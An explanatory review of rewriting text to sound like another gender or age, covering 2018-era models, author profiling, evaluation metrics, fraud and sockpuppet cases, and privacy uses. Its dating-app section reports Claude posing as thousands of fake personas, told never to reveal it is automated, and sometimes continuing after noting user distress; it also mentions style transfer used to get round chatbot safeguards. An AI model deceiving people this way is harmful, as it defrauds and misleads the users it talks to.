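# Rewriting text to sound like another gender or age, and its use in online identity deception

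## How a model rewrites text to sound like another gender or age

A language model can rewrite a message to sound as if someone of another gender or age wrote it. One early system took the line "Gotta say that beard makes you look like a Viking", labelled "male", and produced the female version "Gotta say that hair makes you look like a Mermaid". *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) includes this example and several dozen others, many from social media. A person who fears a stalker could use such a system to hide, and a fraudster could use it to pass as a teenager or a pensioner, though people disagree about how much the wording would help the fraudster.

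Researchers use the term style transfer for changing how a text is written while keeping its meaning. *Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024) gives the example of rewriting "Shut up! the video is starting!" as "Please be quiet, the video will begin shortly." Demographic rewriting is style transfer that aims to change the writer's perceived gender or age, which is what a reader or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) infers from the text, rightly or wrongly.

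Author profiling, the reverse task, infers traits such as gender or age from a person's writing. The two fields depend on each other because a rewriting system has to alter the cues that profilers discover, and developers then use profilers to grade the result. Authorship obfuscation is rewriting meant to keep a profiler from inferring anything about the author.

A false persona is an invented person whom someone presents online as real. A sockpuppet is an account that its operator runs under a false persona so that his own views seem to come from someone else. Neither involves imitating a particular living person, which is a different and harder task. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, cite two criminal cases in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators. To see whether language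 models could imitate individuals in this way, they gave sample reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers to six models available in January 2026 and asked for new text in the same style. Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by reusing sentences and phrases from the samples.

An impersonator therefore needs samples of the victim's writing and has to match them closely enough to pass a comparison. Someone posing only as a type of person, such as a woman in her sixties, needs no such samples, because readers can compare the text only with their general idea of how such women write.

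### The cues that carry gender and age

That general idea has some basis in fact. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 American users and looked for words that one gender used more than the other. Women more often used emoticons, ellipses, exclamation marks, stretched spellings such as "coooooool", abbreviations such as "lol" and "omg", and most family words. Men more often used swear words and the names of teams, athletes and products. Men used such names about 30% more often than women did, and women used emoticons and abbreviations about 40% more often than men did. These are averages, and Bamman and colleagues warn that many of the differences would be hard to notice without counting.

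The largest early source on age is *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013), which studied the Facebook posts of about 75,000 volunteers. Slang, emoticons and the word "homework" distinguished teenagers, "semester" distinguished people aged 19 to 22, and "new job" distinguished those in their middle and late twenties. Words for family members became steadily more common with age. Use of "I" declined over the whole age range, while "we" rose from about 22 onwards. Some cues came from writers describing their own lives. "My wife" and "my girlfriend" were strong signs of a male writer, and "husband" and "boyfriend" of a female one.

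A topic can also be more common in one gender's writing. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, another Facebook study, grouped the words of status updates into topics and compared how often several thousand self-identified men and women used each topic. It calls a topic gender-linked if one gender used it consistently more often than the other.

With enough text, such cues add up. Schwartz and colleagues' classifier guessed gender correctly for 91.9% of people, but it had an average of more than 4,000 words from each person, and a single status update was about 20 words long. The tweet-based systems in *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) also used hundreds of tweets per user. One message has few places to put a cue, which may be partly why rewrites of single messages so often look heavy-handed.

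The subtlest cues are choices between near-synonyms. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) gives a pair of headlines about a recruitment event at the hotel company Hilton. The company "starts its biggest" global career event in the younger version and "launches its largest" in the older one. Both headlines report the same fact, and few readers would think of the writer's age on seeing either.

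The pair comes from Preoţiuc-Pietro, Xu and Ungar (2016), in *Discovering User Attribute Stylistic Differences via Paraphrasing*. They compared phrases that mean the same thing and checked which group preferred each, to isolate differences in style from differences in topic. In the data they released, "young" means under 25 and "old" means over 30.

Few cues separate style from content as cleanly as "biggest" and "largest". Bamman and colleagues point out that "basketball", "bball" and "hoops" all name the same subject but have different connotations. They also cite a blog study by Herring and Paolillo in which women seemed to prefer one set of word classes, such as pronouns, and men another. The difference disappeared when the two researchers compared blogs of the same kind. It arose because women in the sample wrote more diaries, while men wrote more blogs that linked to and commented on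 outside material.

In other work on blogs, however, one group found that style separated male from female bloggers better than content did, according to *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology*, even though the content differed along strongly stereotyped lines. The two findings may be compatible, since the group counted slang and other non-dictionary words as style, along with grammar. Neither finding clearly separates the words a rewriting system may change from those it must leave alone.

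### A purpose-built system from 2018

The obvious way to train a model for this task is to show it the same message written in a man's words and in a woman's, but people rarely write such pairs. Troiano and colleagues list one exception, a crowdsourced collection of about 41,000 parallel sentences that records each writer's gender and age. Most systems of the 2010s had to learn from two separate sets of text whose sentences were not matched to each other.

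Many designers tried to solve this by erasing the original style. Their systems turned a sentence into a list of numbers that was meant to contain no trace of its style, then rebuilt the sentence in the new style. During training, a second program predicted the style from the numbers, and the main system was adjusted to make those predictions less accurate. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether this worked, using positive and negative reviews as the two styles. In one setting, the second program's accuracy fell to 58%, close to the 50% expected from chance. But the numbers still contained information about the style, because a new classifier trained on them afterwards identified it 94.5% of the time.

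So they stopped trying to erase the original style and built a system that only had to overwrite it. The system is now outdated, but its parts show clearly what rewriting text to sound like another gender or age involves.

The encoder, a neural network, converts the original text into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), about one per word. The user chooses a target attribute, say "female" or "65+", and the system looks up the vector it learned for that label. The decoder, a second network, takes the label's vector as its first input and writes the new text one piece at a time, using the encoder's vectors as it goes. To change several attributes at once, the system averages their vectors.

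Training consists of two exercises. In the first, called denoising, the program drops some words from a text and shuffles others, and the model has to restore the original with the help of the true label. Suppose the program removes "husband" from a review labeled "female". The remaining words do not show whether the missing word was "husband" or "wife", but the label helps, so the decoder learns to use it.

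The second exercise, back-translation, comes from machine translation. The model rewrites a real text under a randomly chosen label, then has to turn its rewrite back into the original under the true label. For example, it might turn a man's review into a rough "female" version, then practice reproducing the man's review from that version. This creates the paired examples that nobody had written. The model's rewrites may be poor, but the texts it has to reproduce are always written by people.

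Together the two exercises give the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{AE} \sum_{(x,y)} -\log p_d\big(x \mid e(x_c),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda_{BT} \sum_{(x,y),\,\tilde{y}} -\log p_d\big(x \mid e(d(e(x), \tilde{y})),\, y\big)
$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $y$ is its true label, $x_c$ is the damaged copy, and $\tilde{y}$ is the randomly chosen label. The encoder is $e$ and the decoder is $d$, so $d(e(x), \tilde{y})$ is the rewrite. The expression $p_d(x \mid \ldots)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the original text. Its negative logarithm is close to zero when this probability is close to one, and grows as the probability falls. The first sum penalises the model for failing to repair a damaged text, and the second for failing to recover the original text from its own rewrite.

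The two weights, $\lambda_{AE}$ and $\lambda_{BT}$, set how much each failure counts. Subramanian and colleagues kept $\lambda_{BT}$ at 1 and gradually lowered $\lambda_{AE}$ from 1 to 0 over the first 300,000 training steps. The model therefore learned to produce readable text early on, and the rest of its training focused on rewriting.

The formula doesn't measure whether the rewrite preserves the original's meaning. The model has to keep enough information to reconstruct the original, which is a weaker requirement. If it changed every "wife" to "husband" when rewriting a review and every "husband" to "wife" when reversing the change, it would recover the original perfectly and incur no penalty, even though the rewritten review would mean something different.

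Another component, pooling, controls how closely the rewrite follows the original. When the decoder receives one vector per word, it tends to copy the text and change only an occasional word. Subramanian and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring vectors, keeping only the largest value in each position. The window is the number of vectors merged at a time. A window of one changes nothing, while a window as long as the text reduces the whole message to a single vector, which makes it easy to change the style but also to lose details. They chose a window of five.

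### Where the labels came from

The system learned what "female" or "65+" sounds like from labelled text, so it matters where the labels came from. For gender, it used about 2.7 million restaurant reviews from Yelp. Yelp did not state the reviewers' gender, so Subramanian and colleagues inferred it by looking up each reviewer's name in a list of American baby names, and discarded the reviews where this failed. They could not do the same for Amazon reviews because so few Amazon users go by their real names.

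Assigning gender by first name was common practice, and Bamman and colleagues did it too. They defend it for studying averages on the grounds that half of their users had a name at least 99.6% associated with one gender. But they had to assume that people on Twitter mostly give their true names. A man posting under a woman's name would enter the data as a woman, which is a drawback if the data is later used to help judge false personas.

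For the social media examples, including the beard and the mermaid, Subramanian and colleagues had information on gender and on two age groups, 18 to 24 and 65 and over, with nobody in between. To make the data less noisy, they trained a classifier for each attribute and kept only the texts it classified with high confidence.

That filter probably removed more than noise. A classifier is most confident about people who write most like the average for their group, so the filter favours stereotyped examples. Bamman and colleagues looked at the people such a filter would tend to remove. When they grouped Twitter users by vocabulary alone, 1,242 men landed in groups made up mostly of women, and 1,052 women landed in groups made up mostly of men. Some groups also reversed the average differences between men and women. Women overall used standard dictionary words less than men did, but members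 of the most female group, which was 90% women, used them more.

Users whose gender the classifier got wrong also had fewer friends of their own gender on Twitter, so their language fitted their social circle. Bamman and colleagues treat these users as evidence that there are many ways of writing as a woman or as a man. A rewriting system whose training data leaves these users out will learn fewer of those ways.

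Troiano and colleagues criticise the field more broadly because it "treats gender and age as biological facts". The usual system converts text between two genders or two age groups. It doesn't account for people who fit neither gender label, or whose writing changes with the setting. It measures age in years, although a parent of 22 and a student of 22 may write very differently. Gender and age are also linked, because men and women often do certain things at different ages, so a rewrite that changes one attribute may also alter the other. A developer could answer, with some justification, that someone who wants to be taken for a woman only needs to match readers' expectations, including stereotypes, but then the tool's output is not evidence of how women write.

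### What the rewrites change

The published rewrites show what a system of this kind learned from its data. Those below come from Subramanian and colleagues.

| Change of label | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 to 65+ | "Y'all are cute tho" | "Hi, you are cute folks" |
| 65+ to 18–24 | "Fantastic picture, Peter you look younger all the time" | "Osm pic Peter you look younger all the time" |
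| Male to female | "my wife and i always enjoy coming here for dinner" | "my husband and i always stop by here for lunch" |
| 65+ to 18–24 | "Reality leaves a lot to the imagination John Lennon" | "Reality leaves a lot of memes - John Cena" |
| 18–24 to 65+ | "You cheated on me but now I know nothing about loyalty" | "You cheated on America but now I know nothing about patriotism" |

The first two rewrites come close to the textbook definition of style transfer. The third changes the wife to a husband, which could be considered the point of the exercise, but it also changes dinner to lunch and recommends a veggie burrito where the original recommends a restaurant by name. The last rewrite changes the meaning of the original, turning a complaint about an unfaithful lover into one about an unpatriotic citizen.

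This fits the system's own definition of content, which Subramanian and colleagues give as anything in a text that does not depend on the attribute. If older people in the training data write more about America and younger people more about being cheated on, both subjects count as style, and the model can exchange them. Mukherjee and Dušek report that the field usually defines style in a similar way, as whatever separates one labelled collection of texts from another. One of their standard examples of style transfer turns "The food is tasteless" into "The food is delicious".

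A variant of the 2018 model learned an explicit preference for certain words under each label. "Manicure", "bridesmaids" and "hubby" were among its most female words, and "ammo", "plumber" and "wife" were among its most male. Subramanian and colleagues write that they do not condone such stereotypes and hope models that expose them will help researchers who study bias.

### How researchers score a rewrite

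Troiano and colleagues say that a successful rewrite must show the new attribute, keep the content, and read as though a person wrote it. Each requirement has a commonly used automatic metric.

Attribute accuracy is the share of rewrites that a classifier assigns to the target group. The classifier normally trains on the same kind of labelled text as the rewriting system, so it learns the same associations. A rewrite that adds "hubby" may well be classified as a woman's, even if a human reader would not believe a woman wrote it. The 2018 system reached about 59% for gender on restaurant reviews, compared with 50% for guessing.

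Researchers usually measure content preservation with BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts the word sequences the rewrite shares with the original. This is a crude proxy because "You cheated on America" shares most of its words with "You cheated on me" but means something else, while an exact paraphrase in different words would score far lower. Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each next word.

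The first two measures trade off against each other, as Mukherjee and Dušek note. A program that returns its input unchanged gets a perfect score for content but does no better than chance on the attribute. Subramanian and colleagues show the opposite problem in a version of their model that was very good at turning negative reviews into positive ones. Given a complaint about the food and service on two visits, it produced praise for the "best chinese food in town", though the original did not mention Chinese food. A high score on one measure therefore means little without the scores on the other two.

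Human raters are the natural check on whether a rewrite sounds like the target gender, but researchers do not always ask them. Troiano and colleagues report that Sudhakar and colleagues asked raters only about fluency and meaning, because they considered gender too hard for raters to judge.

### From trained systems to prompts

Few people would build such a system today. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) traces the field from hand-written rules, through trained systems like the one above, to general language models that rewrite text on request. These models were trained on so much varied writing that they already capture something of how different people sound. The user supplies a message and a plain-language instruction, called a prompt, and needs no labelled data or training. The results depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and Mukherjee and colleagues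 found that extra training on examples still brought clear improvements.

The target style can now come from a sample text instead of a label from a fixed list. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), the model first describes the sample using the linguist Douglas Biber's framework for comparing kinds of writing. It then reduces the description to a few adjectives and rewrites another text to fit them.

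In *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025) prompted Llama 2, a fairly small chat model from 2023, to paraphrase 1,954 short descriptions of social situations in male, female, gender-ambiguous, young, middle-aged and old versions. One prompt for gender only named the groups. Another also listed traits from the research literature, describing men as direct and competitive and women as tentative and polite. To compare the two prompts, they scored a tenth of the texts with a tool that rates words as more male or more female. The female version scored as more female than the male version 72% of the time when the prompt only named the groups, and 64% of the time when it also listed the traits.

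The model did better when the prompt only named the group than when it used the researchers' list. But the gap is small for a sample of roughly 200 texts, and changing only the model's settings lowered the 72% to as little as 53%. The safer conclusion is that one word naming the group was enough, whereas the task had taken millions of labelled sentences in 2018.

The stereotypes persisted after the change of method. Llama 2's versions meant to sound young contained the word "totally" 753 times. "Buddies" was the most distinctive word in its male versions and "gently" in its female ones, while the versions meant to sound old often used "lovely", "dear" and "delightful". Llama 2 also still altered content. Arora and colleagues examined cases in which a paraphrase had led a question-answering model to a wrong answer. When only the female version had done so, about a third of the paraphrases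 contained information that was missing from the original, often added niceness or politeness. When only the male version had, about 9% did. These figures cover only paraphrases that led to wrong answers, so the rates for all paraphrases may well be lower, and larger models of 2026 may alter content less.

A general model can also shift the apparent gender of a text without being asked. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 3 carried out ordinary requests, such as correcting a text's grammar or rephrasing it. Classifiers that predicted the writer's gender afterwards leaned towards "male". The effect was small but appeared across the models and prompts.

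## The view that rewriting makes false identities cheap and harmful

If one word in a prompt can make a message sound female or old, a deceiver no longer needs to be good at imitating how other people write. People who see this as a serious danger expect false personas to multiply, because a smaller group will be able to run more of them for longer. Most of their evidence comes from cases in which a model wrote a persona's messages from scratch, so it applies only partly to demographic rewriting, which is a narrower task.

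### What the warnings cover

Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) is an early warning, published four months after the chatbot's release. Experts at the European Union's police agency had tested in workshops how ChatGPT could help with a range of crimes. They concluded that a model could "impersonate the style of speech of specific individuals or groups", and that criminals could abuse this at scale to win victims' trust.

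The warning does not mention gender or age, though the word "groups" could cover both. It is also a forecast of what criminals could do with the models of early 2023, and Europol gave no case of anyone posing as a member of a group. Most of Europol's discussion of fraud is about using models to correct the bad grammar and spelling that used to give away phishing messages (messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords). A fraudster with basic English could now write messages that read like a bank's. Europol mentions style transfer itself only as one of several ways users had got round ChatGPT's safeguards.

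In *Text Style Transfer: A Review and Experimental Evaluation*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) observe that most of the methods they review can be applied to any labelled collection of texts, and they list gender as a possible label beside sentiment, formality and political slant. Someone who has built a tool for making emails more formal has therefore done most of the work needed to make them sound female. Mukherjee and colleagues say the ethics of style transfer are often overlooked and have become pressing as the technology nears everyday use, but they also count disguising one's writing style among its benefits because it protects privacy. Neither Hu and Lee's observation nor Mukherjee's concern is a warning about false personas of a particular gender or age, so the case for that danger rests on the argument that rewriting makes such personas easier to create.

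### The argument from cost and scale

A false persona has to sound convincing over many messages. Almost anyone can write one convincing message, but the target of a romance fraud may read thousands of words over several weeks of chat, about as much text as the Facebook classifier had from each person. People do not count words as a classifier does, but a young man posing as a retired nurse still has many chances to make a mistake.

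Avoiding such slips used to take skill and labour. The operator had to remember an invented life, write in a consistent voice and answer promptly, which is why scam compounds employ so many people to chat. One operator could therefore deceive only a few people carefully. Europol notes that criminals had to produce deceptive messages themselves, and that those who sent them in bulk often gave themselves away through errors or vague content.

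A language model supplies much of that skill and labour. The operator describes the persona once, and the model applies the description to every reply. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested whether small models can stay in character. The models answered posts from 180 Reddit discussions as eight personas, each defined by a structured description of its ideological stance, tone and some stylistic markers. These personas were built around ideology, but the same description could include a gender and an age.

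One operator can then run many personas at once. A little arithmetic shows why this might matter even if the personas are no more convincing than before. Suppose each conversation costs the operator $c$, a share $p$ of targets pay, and those who pay lose $v$ on average. The fraud is profitable when

$$
p\,v > c
$$

In a hypothetical fraud that takes an average of \$1,000 from each victim and costs \$50 per conversation, more than one in 20 targets must fall for it to make a profit. If a model cuts the cost to 50 cents, the fraud breaks even at one in 2,000. Cheaper text can therefore make a fraud worthwhile without fooling a larger share of people.

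This argument is weakest on how much of the saved effort comes from sounding like a given gender or age. The model also writes fluent English quickly and keeps track of what the persona has already said, and a fraudster may value those abilities more. Writing is also only part of the work, since a persona needs an account and photographs, and the target may eventually ask for a video call.

### The dating apps of 2026

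An operation described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) partly supports this argument. A China-based app studio used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

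Users in the United States swiped through a feed in which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas and the rest were real people, with no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, which users could refill by buying in-app coins. The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

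Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or roughly 500 per persona and up to 94 for each person contacted. A person typing one message a minute for eight hours every day would write 6,720 in that time, so matching Claude's output would have taken about 350 people.

The model had replaced nearly all the writing, but the studio still needed people to prove that a real person existed. It recruited gig workers to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, which persuaded users that the app was genuine. These workers hardly wrote anything either. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

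Claude wrote the messages from scratch rather than rewriting human drafts. Anthropic does not give the personas' genders or ages. The profiles presumably stated both, since dating apps normally match people by them, but it is unknown whether the studio also shaped the wording to fit. Anthropic does not estimate how much money users lost. It presents its cases as unusually notable examples of misuse, so this one does not show how common such operations are.

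The case also shows why it is hard to rely on the model itself to refuse. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible from inside a conversation. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in persona.

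### Romance fraud and its cost

Romance fraud is the best-documented harm attributed to AI-written personas. Anthropic (2025) reported that a scammer was offering others a romance scam bot on the messaging service Telegram to generate dating messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to attract young men in Indonesia. Its operators typed some prompts into ChatGPT themselves and left other conversations to an automated chatbot. According to Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), they pressed their targets to complete tasks that required large payments.

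The fraudsters in the Cambodian case chose their targets by gender and age. That is different from making their own messages sound like a particular gender and age, though a fake agency courting young men would have reason to do both. OpenAI also points out that romance scams were common long before AI, so these cases do not show how much the models contributed.

IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, puts losses to confidence and romance fraud at \$929 million for 2025. That was 38% more than the year before, and people over 60 lost more than half of the money, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. Cyber-enabled fraud of all kinds cost victims more than \$17.7 billion, up from \$16 billion in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

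How much of this involves AI is harder to establish. The FBI's 2025 figures were the first in the centre's 25 years to include a section on AI-related scams, as noted in Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The section covers 22,364 complaints and losses of almost \$893 million. Security Point Break (2026), a news site, breaks the sum down by type of crime:

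| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | \$8.6 billion | \$632 million |
| Business email compromise | \$3 billion | \$30.3 million |
| Tech support | \$2.1 billion | just over \$19 million |
| Confidence or romance | \$929 million | just over \$19 million |

Complaints that mention AI therefore account for about 2% of the money lost to romance fraud. The true share is probably higher, because victims can mention AI only if they noticed it, and the dating apps' users had no reliable way to tell. Some invented romances also end in a fake investment, and the FBI may count those as investment fraud. But a mention of AI can refer to a cloned voice or a faked video as well as to text, and the fraud might have succeeded without AI. None of these figures isolates messages written to sound like a particular gender or age.

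### The experiment on r/changemyview

People can also use false personas to win arguments by claiming to speak as members of a group. The best-documented example with AI-written text is an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich joined these debates through 34 accounts, using language models to write all the comments. They did not tell the members or moderators, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content.

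The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how software randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that its replies would match the forum's style and unwritten rules.

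For each post, the models produced 16 candidate replies. Another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The draft covers 1,061 posts, but the analysis excludes those that were later deleted, leaving 478.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
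|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human replies | 2.7% | 2–3% |

All three conditions did far better than ordinary members, but style and demographic detail do not seem to be the reason. Knowing the poster's gender, age and other traits made no measurable difference. The condition designed to match the community's writing style did worst, but it also used a different model, which may explain the gap.

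The uproar that followed was about invented identities. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) told members that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment was written as if by a man who had been the victim of statutory rape by a 22-year-old woman when he was 15, more than two decades earlier.

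Gender and age are central to that last comment, but the persona states them in his story, so the reader does not have to infer from his choice of words that he is a man approaching 40 or older. The comment was also not a rewrite of anyone's draft, since the researchers told the moderators that they had written no comments themselves. According to Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the planned prompt allowed the model to make up a persona and past experiences.

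Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common such claims were in the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors in the 100 identity labels they checked by hand. The account claimed an identity in the first person in 42.9% of the comments, while 64.7% appealed to personal experience and only 3.9% cited formal credentials. The models may have appealed to experience much more often than they cited credentials because such appeals are easy to make and almost impossible to check. Earlier research cited in the paper found that most human-written counter-arguments on the forum made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed's figures do not show how often the accounts claimed a particular gender or age.

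The experiment cannot show whether the false identities changed anyone's mind. None of its three conditions prohibited false identities, so none can serve as a comparison, and the released comments are not labeled by condition. Forum members also asked how the researchers could know that the users their accounts persuaded were human.

*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments. That supports the fear that such accounts can blend into a community. But Reddit had already removed all but 13 of the accounts for breaking its terms of service by the time the moderators published a list of those still active.

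The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal and the insights important. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

These accounts are sockpuppets only in a loose sense, because the researchers had no cause of their own and argued against whatever view a poster held. A lobby group or government could use the same method to promote a cause. Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports of covert influence campaigns that used language models to write comments and invent personas, though some of these campaigns failed to gain traction. The use of sockpuppets with AI-written identities is therefore documented, but their ability to shift opinion on a large scale is still only a prediction.

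### Damage to the groups portrayed

A false persona can also harm real members of the group it imitates. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator objects that the accounts called themselves black men and survivors of sexual assault when this was "manifestly untrue". Someone who learns that one survivor's story was invented may be slower to believe a real survivor. Invented members of a group, such as the black opponent of Black Lives Matter, can also make a position look more common within the group than it is.

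Stereotypes add to the harm. A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article asked whether a model's "single Black parent" reflects actual single Black parents or is a remix of stereotypes and false statements about them. The same question applies to demographic rewriting, because Llama 2's paraphrases drew on such stereotypes. On a forum with many personas written that way, the stereotypes would appear to be the group's own voice.

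The invented claims are documented, but nobody has measured the alleged harm to the groups or to the forum as a whole in these cases. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust.

### Harms that remain forecasts

The most serious fear is that an adult will use a model to write like a child and gain a child's trust. Adults posed as children online long before language models, but the use of models for this is still a prediction. Europol mentions child sexual abuse only as one of the subjects a criminal could learn about from a chatbot. Anthropic's 2026 report includes no such case, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because child safety is not among the seven areas of harm the report covers.

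The argument that rewriting saves effort also applies differently when the target is a child. Someone can do great harm by deceiving a single child, without holding thousands of conversations, so how convincing the writing is matters more than how much of it can be produced. The 2018 system would have been a poor tool for this because its youngest age label was 18 to 24. General models have no such fixed list of labels, which is a reason for concern even without a documented case.

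Minors might also use a model to pass as adults on services that estimate age from what users write. A 13-year-old whose rewritten messages sounded older could lose the protections meant for children. Rewriting adds nothing on a website that only asks for a date of birth, because a false date is enough. This too is a forecast, and its importance depends on how many services come to estimate age from writing.

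Fake reviews are closer to what existing tools can do. Europol predicted that criminals would use ChatGPT to generate fake social media engagement, for instance to promote a fraudulent investment, though it cited no actual case. The 2018 system could already turn a man's restaurant review into a woman's, if clumsily. A dishonest restaurant owner could write one favourable review and have a model produce versions that seem to be by a student, a father and a pensioner. Few readers follow a reviewer from one review to the next, so each persona would only have to be convincing for a paragraph. The rewriting would mainly keep the reviews from all sounding like the owner.

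## The view that rewriting protects people who need to hide their gender or age

Rewriting that disguises a restaurant owner's fake reviews can also hide who wrote an honest one. Privacy researchers start from this protective use and see author profiling as the main danger, because it lets companies, governments and hostile readers sort people by traits they never chose to reveal. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *A4NT*, point out that a pseudonym or a masked internet address does not protect a writer from profiling, since the cues are in the text itself. People can disguise their own style, but even skilled authors find it hard to do so consistently, which leaves automatic rewriting as one of the few defences a writer controls.

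### Who has reason to hide

*Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing* (Reddy and Knight, 2016) presents evidence of the harm that writers hope to avoid. Some women on online forums try to appear male to escape harassment or keep their authority, and many female authors have used male pen names for the same purpose. One study the paper cites found that Google showed fewer ads for high-paying jobs to users profiled as female. That study examined Google's ad settings rather than anyone's writing, so it shows how being labelled female can harm someone but doesn't measure how often a text reveals the writer's gender. But Twitter was already using people's posts and profiles to infer their gender for advertisers, and reported more than 90% accuracy.

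Whistleblowers and dissidents face greater risks. In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) warn that institutions can identify them by their writing style and expose them to harassment or legal action. For these writers, hiding gender and age matters mainly because those details can help identify them. If any of 40 employees could have leaked a memo, learning that the leaker is a woman over 55 might narrow the suspects to three.

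The argument that rewriting protects older job applicants, minors and transgender people rests more on reasoning than on measured harm. An applicant of 60 may fear that an employer will reject a letter that sounds old-fashioned, although the dates on her CV would often reveal her age. A 14-year-old may be safer if adult strangers cannot tell how old she is, and Shetty's system can make a teenager's writing resemble an adult's. Classifiers may label a transgender woman's writing male, and moving the text towards "female" would correct that error. Reddy and Knight allow for users who want to strengthen the signs of their gender so that classifiers get it right.

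Language models have made it easy to profile people from ordinary posts, inferring personal traits almost as accurately as humans do (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*). Deleting "I am 25" from a comment does not hide the writer's age if the comment also mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests will usually still guess someone's age, because the request looks harmless (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*). Writers therefore have to protect themselves before they post.

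### From word substitution to language models

Reddy and Knight's tool replaced one word at a time. It first measured how strongly each word $f$ went with a gender $y$ in a large collection of labelled posts:

$$
\mathrm{nPMI}(f,y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(f,y)}{P(f)\,P(y)}}{-\log P(f,y)}
$$

Here $P(f,y)$ is the probability of finding the word and the gender together, and $P(f)P(y)$ is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. The score is positive when the word occurs with that gender more often than expected by chance. Subtracting the word's score for the other gender shows how strongly the word leans toward one gender over the other.

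When a word was more typical of the other gender than of the one the user had chosen, the program looked for replacements that had a similar meaning and grammatical role but were more typical of the chosen gender. It then picked the one that best fitted the two words on either side. A threshold set how similar the meaning had to be.

Reddy and Knight trained their rewriting tool on one set of users and tested it against a classifier trained on another. Before any rewriting, the classifier misidentified the gender of 30% of the Twitter users. That rose to 52% when the tool changed 6% of the words and punctuation marks, and to 78% when a looser threshold let it change 15%. On Yelp the figures were 25%, 65% and 92%. Some rewrites kept the meaning, such as "Took my buddy here" for "Took my friend here", but others changed it, such as "I like paninis a lot" for "I like burgers a lot". The classifier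 only counted words, so it was easy to fool by swapping them, and nobody tested whether the rewrites fooled human readers.

Shetty and colleagues' system, A4NT, rewrote whole sentences. It used adversarial training, in which one network rewrites a teenager's sentences to resemble an adult's while another learns to tell the rewrites from real adult writing. Each network improves in response to the other. Training also penalized changes in meaning.

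They tested it on a large collection of blogs and scored the age and gender classifiers by F1, which combines how many members of a group a classifier finds with how often it is right about them. A perfect classifier scores 1. The version that kept the meaning best lowered the gender score from 0.75 to 0.39 and the age score from 0.88 to 0.32. Random guessing would score 0.54 for age. The average score of ten age classifiers that the system had never trained against fell from 0.85 to 0.53. Translating sentences through several languages and back to English, which was the usual automatic method at the time, barely helped.

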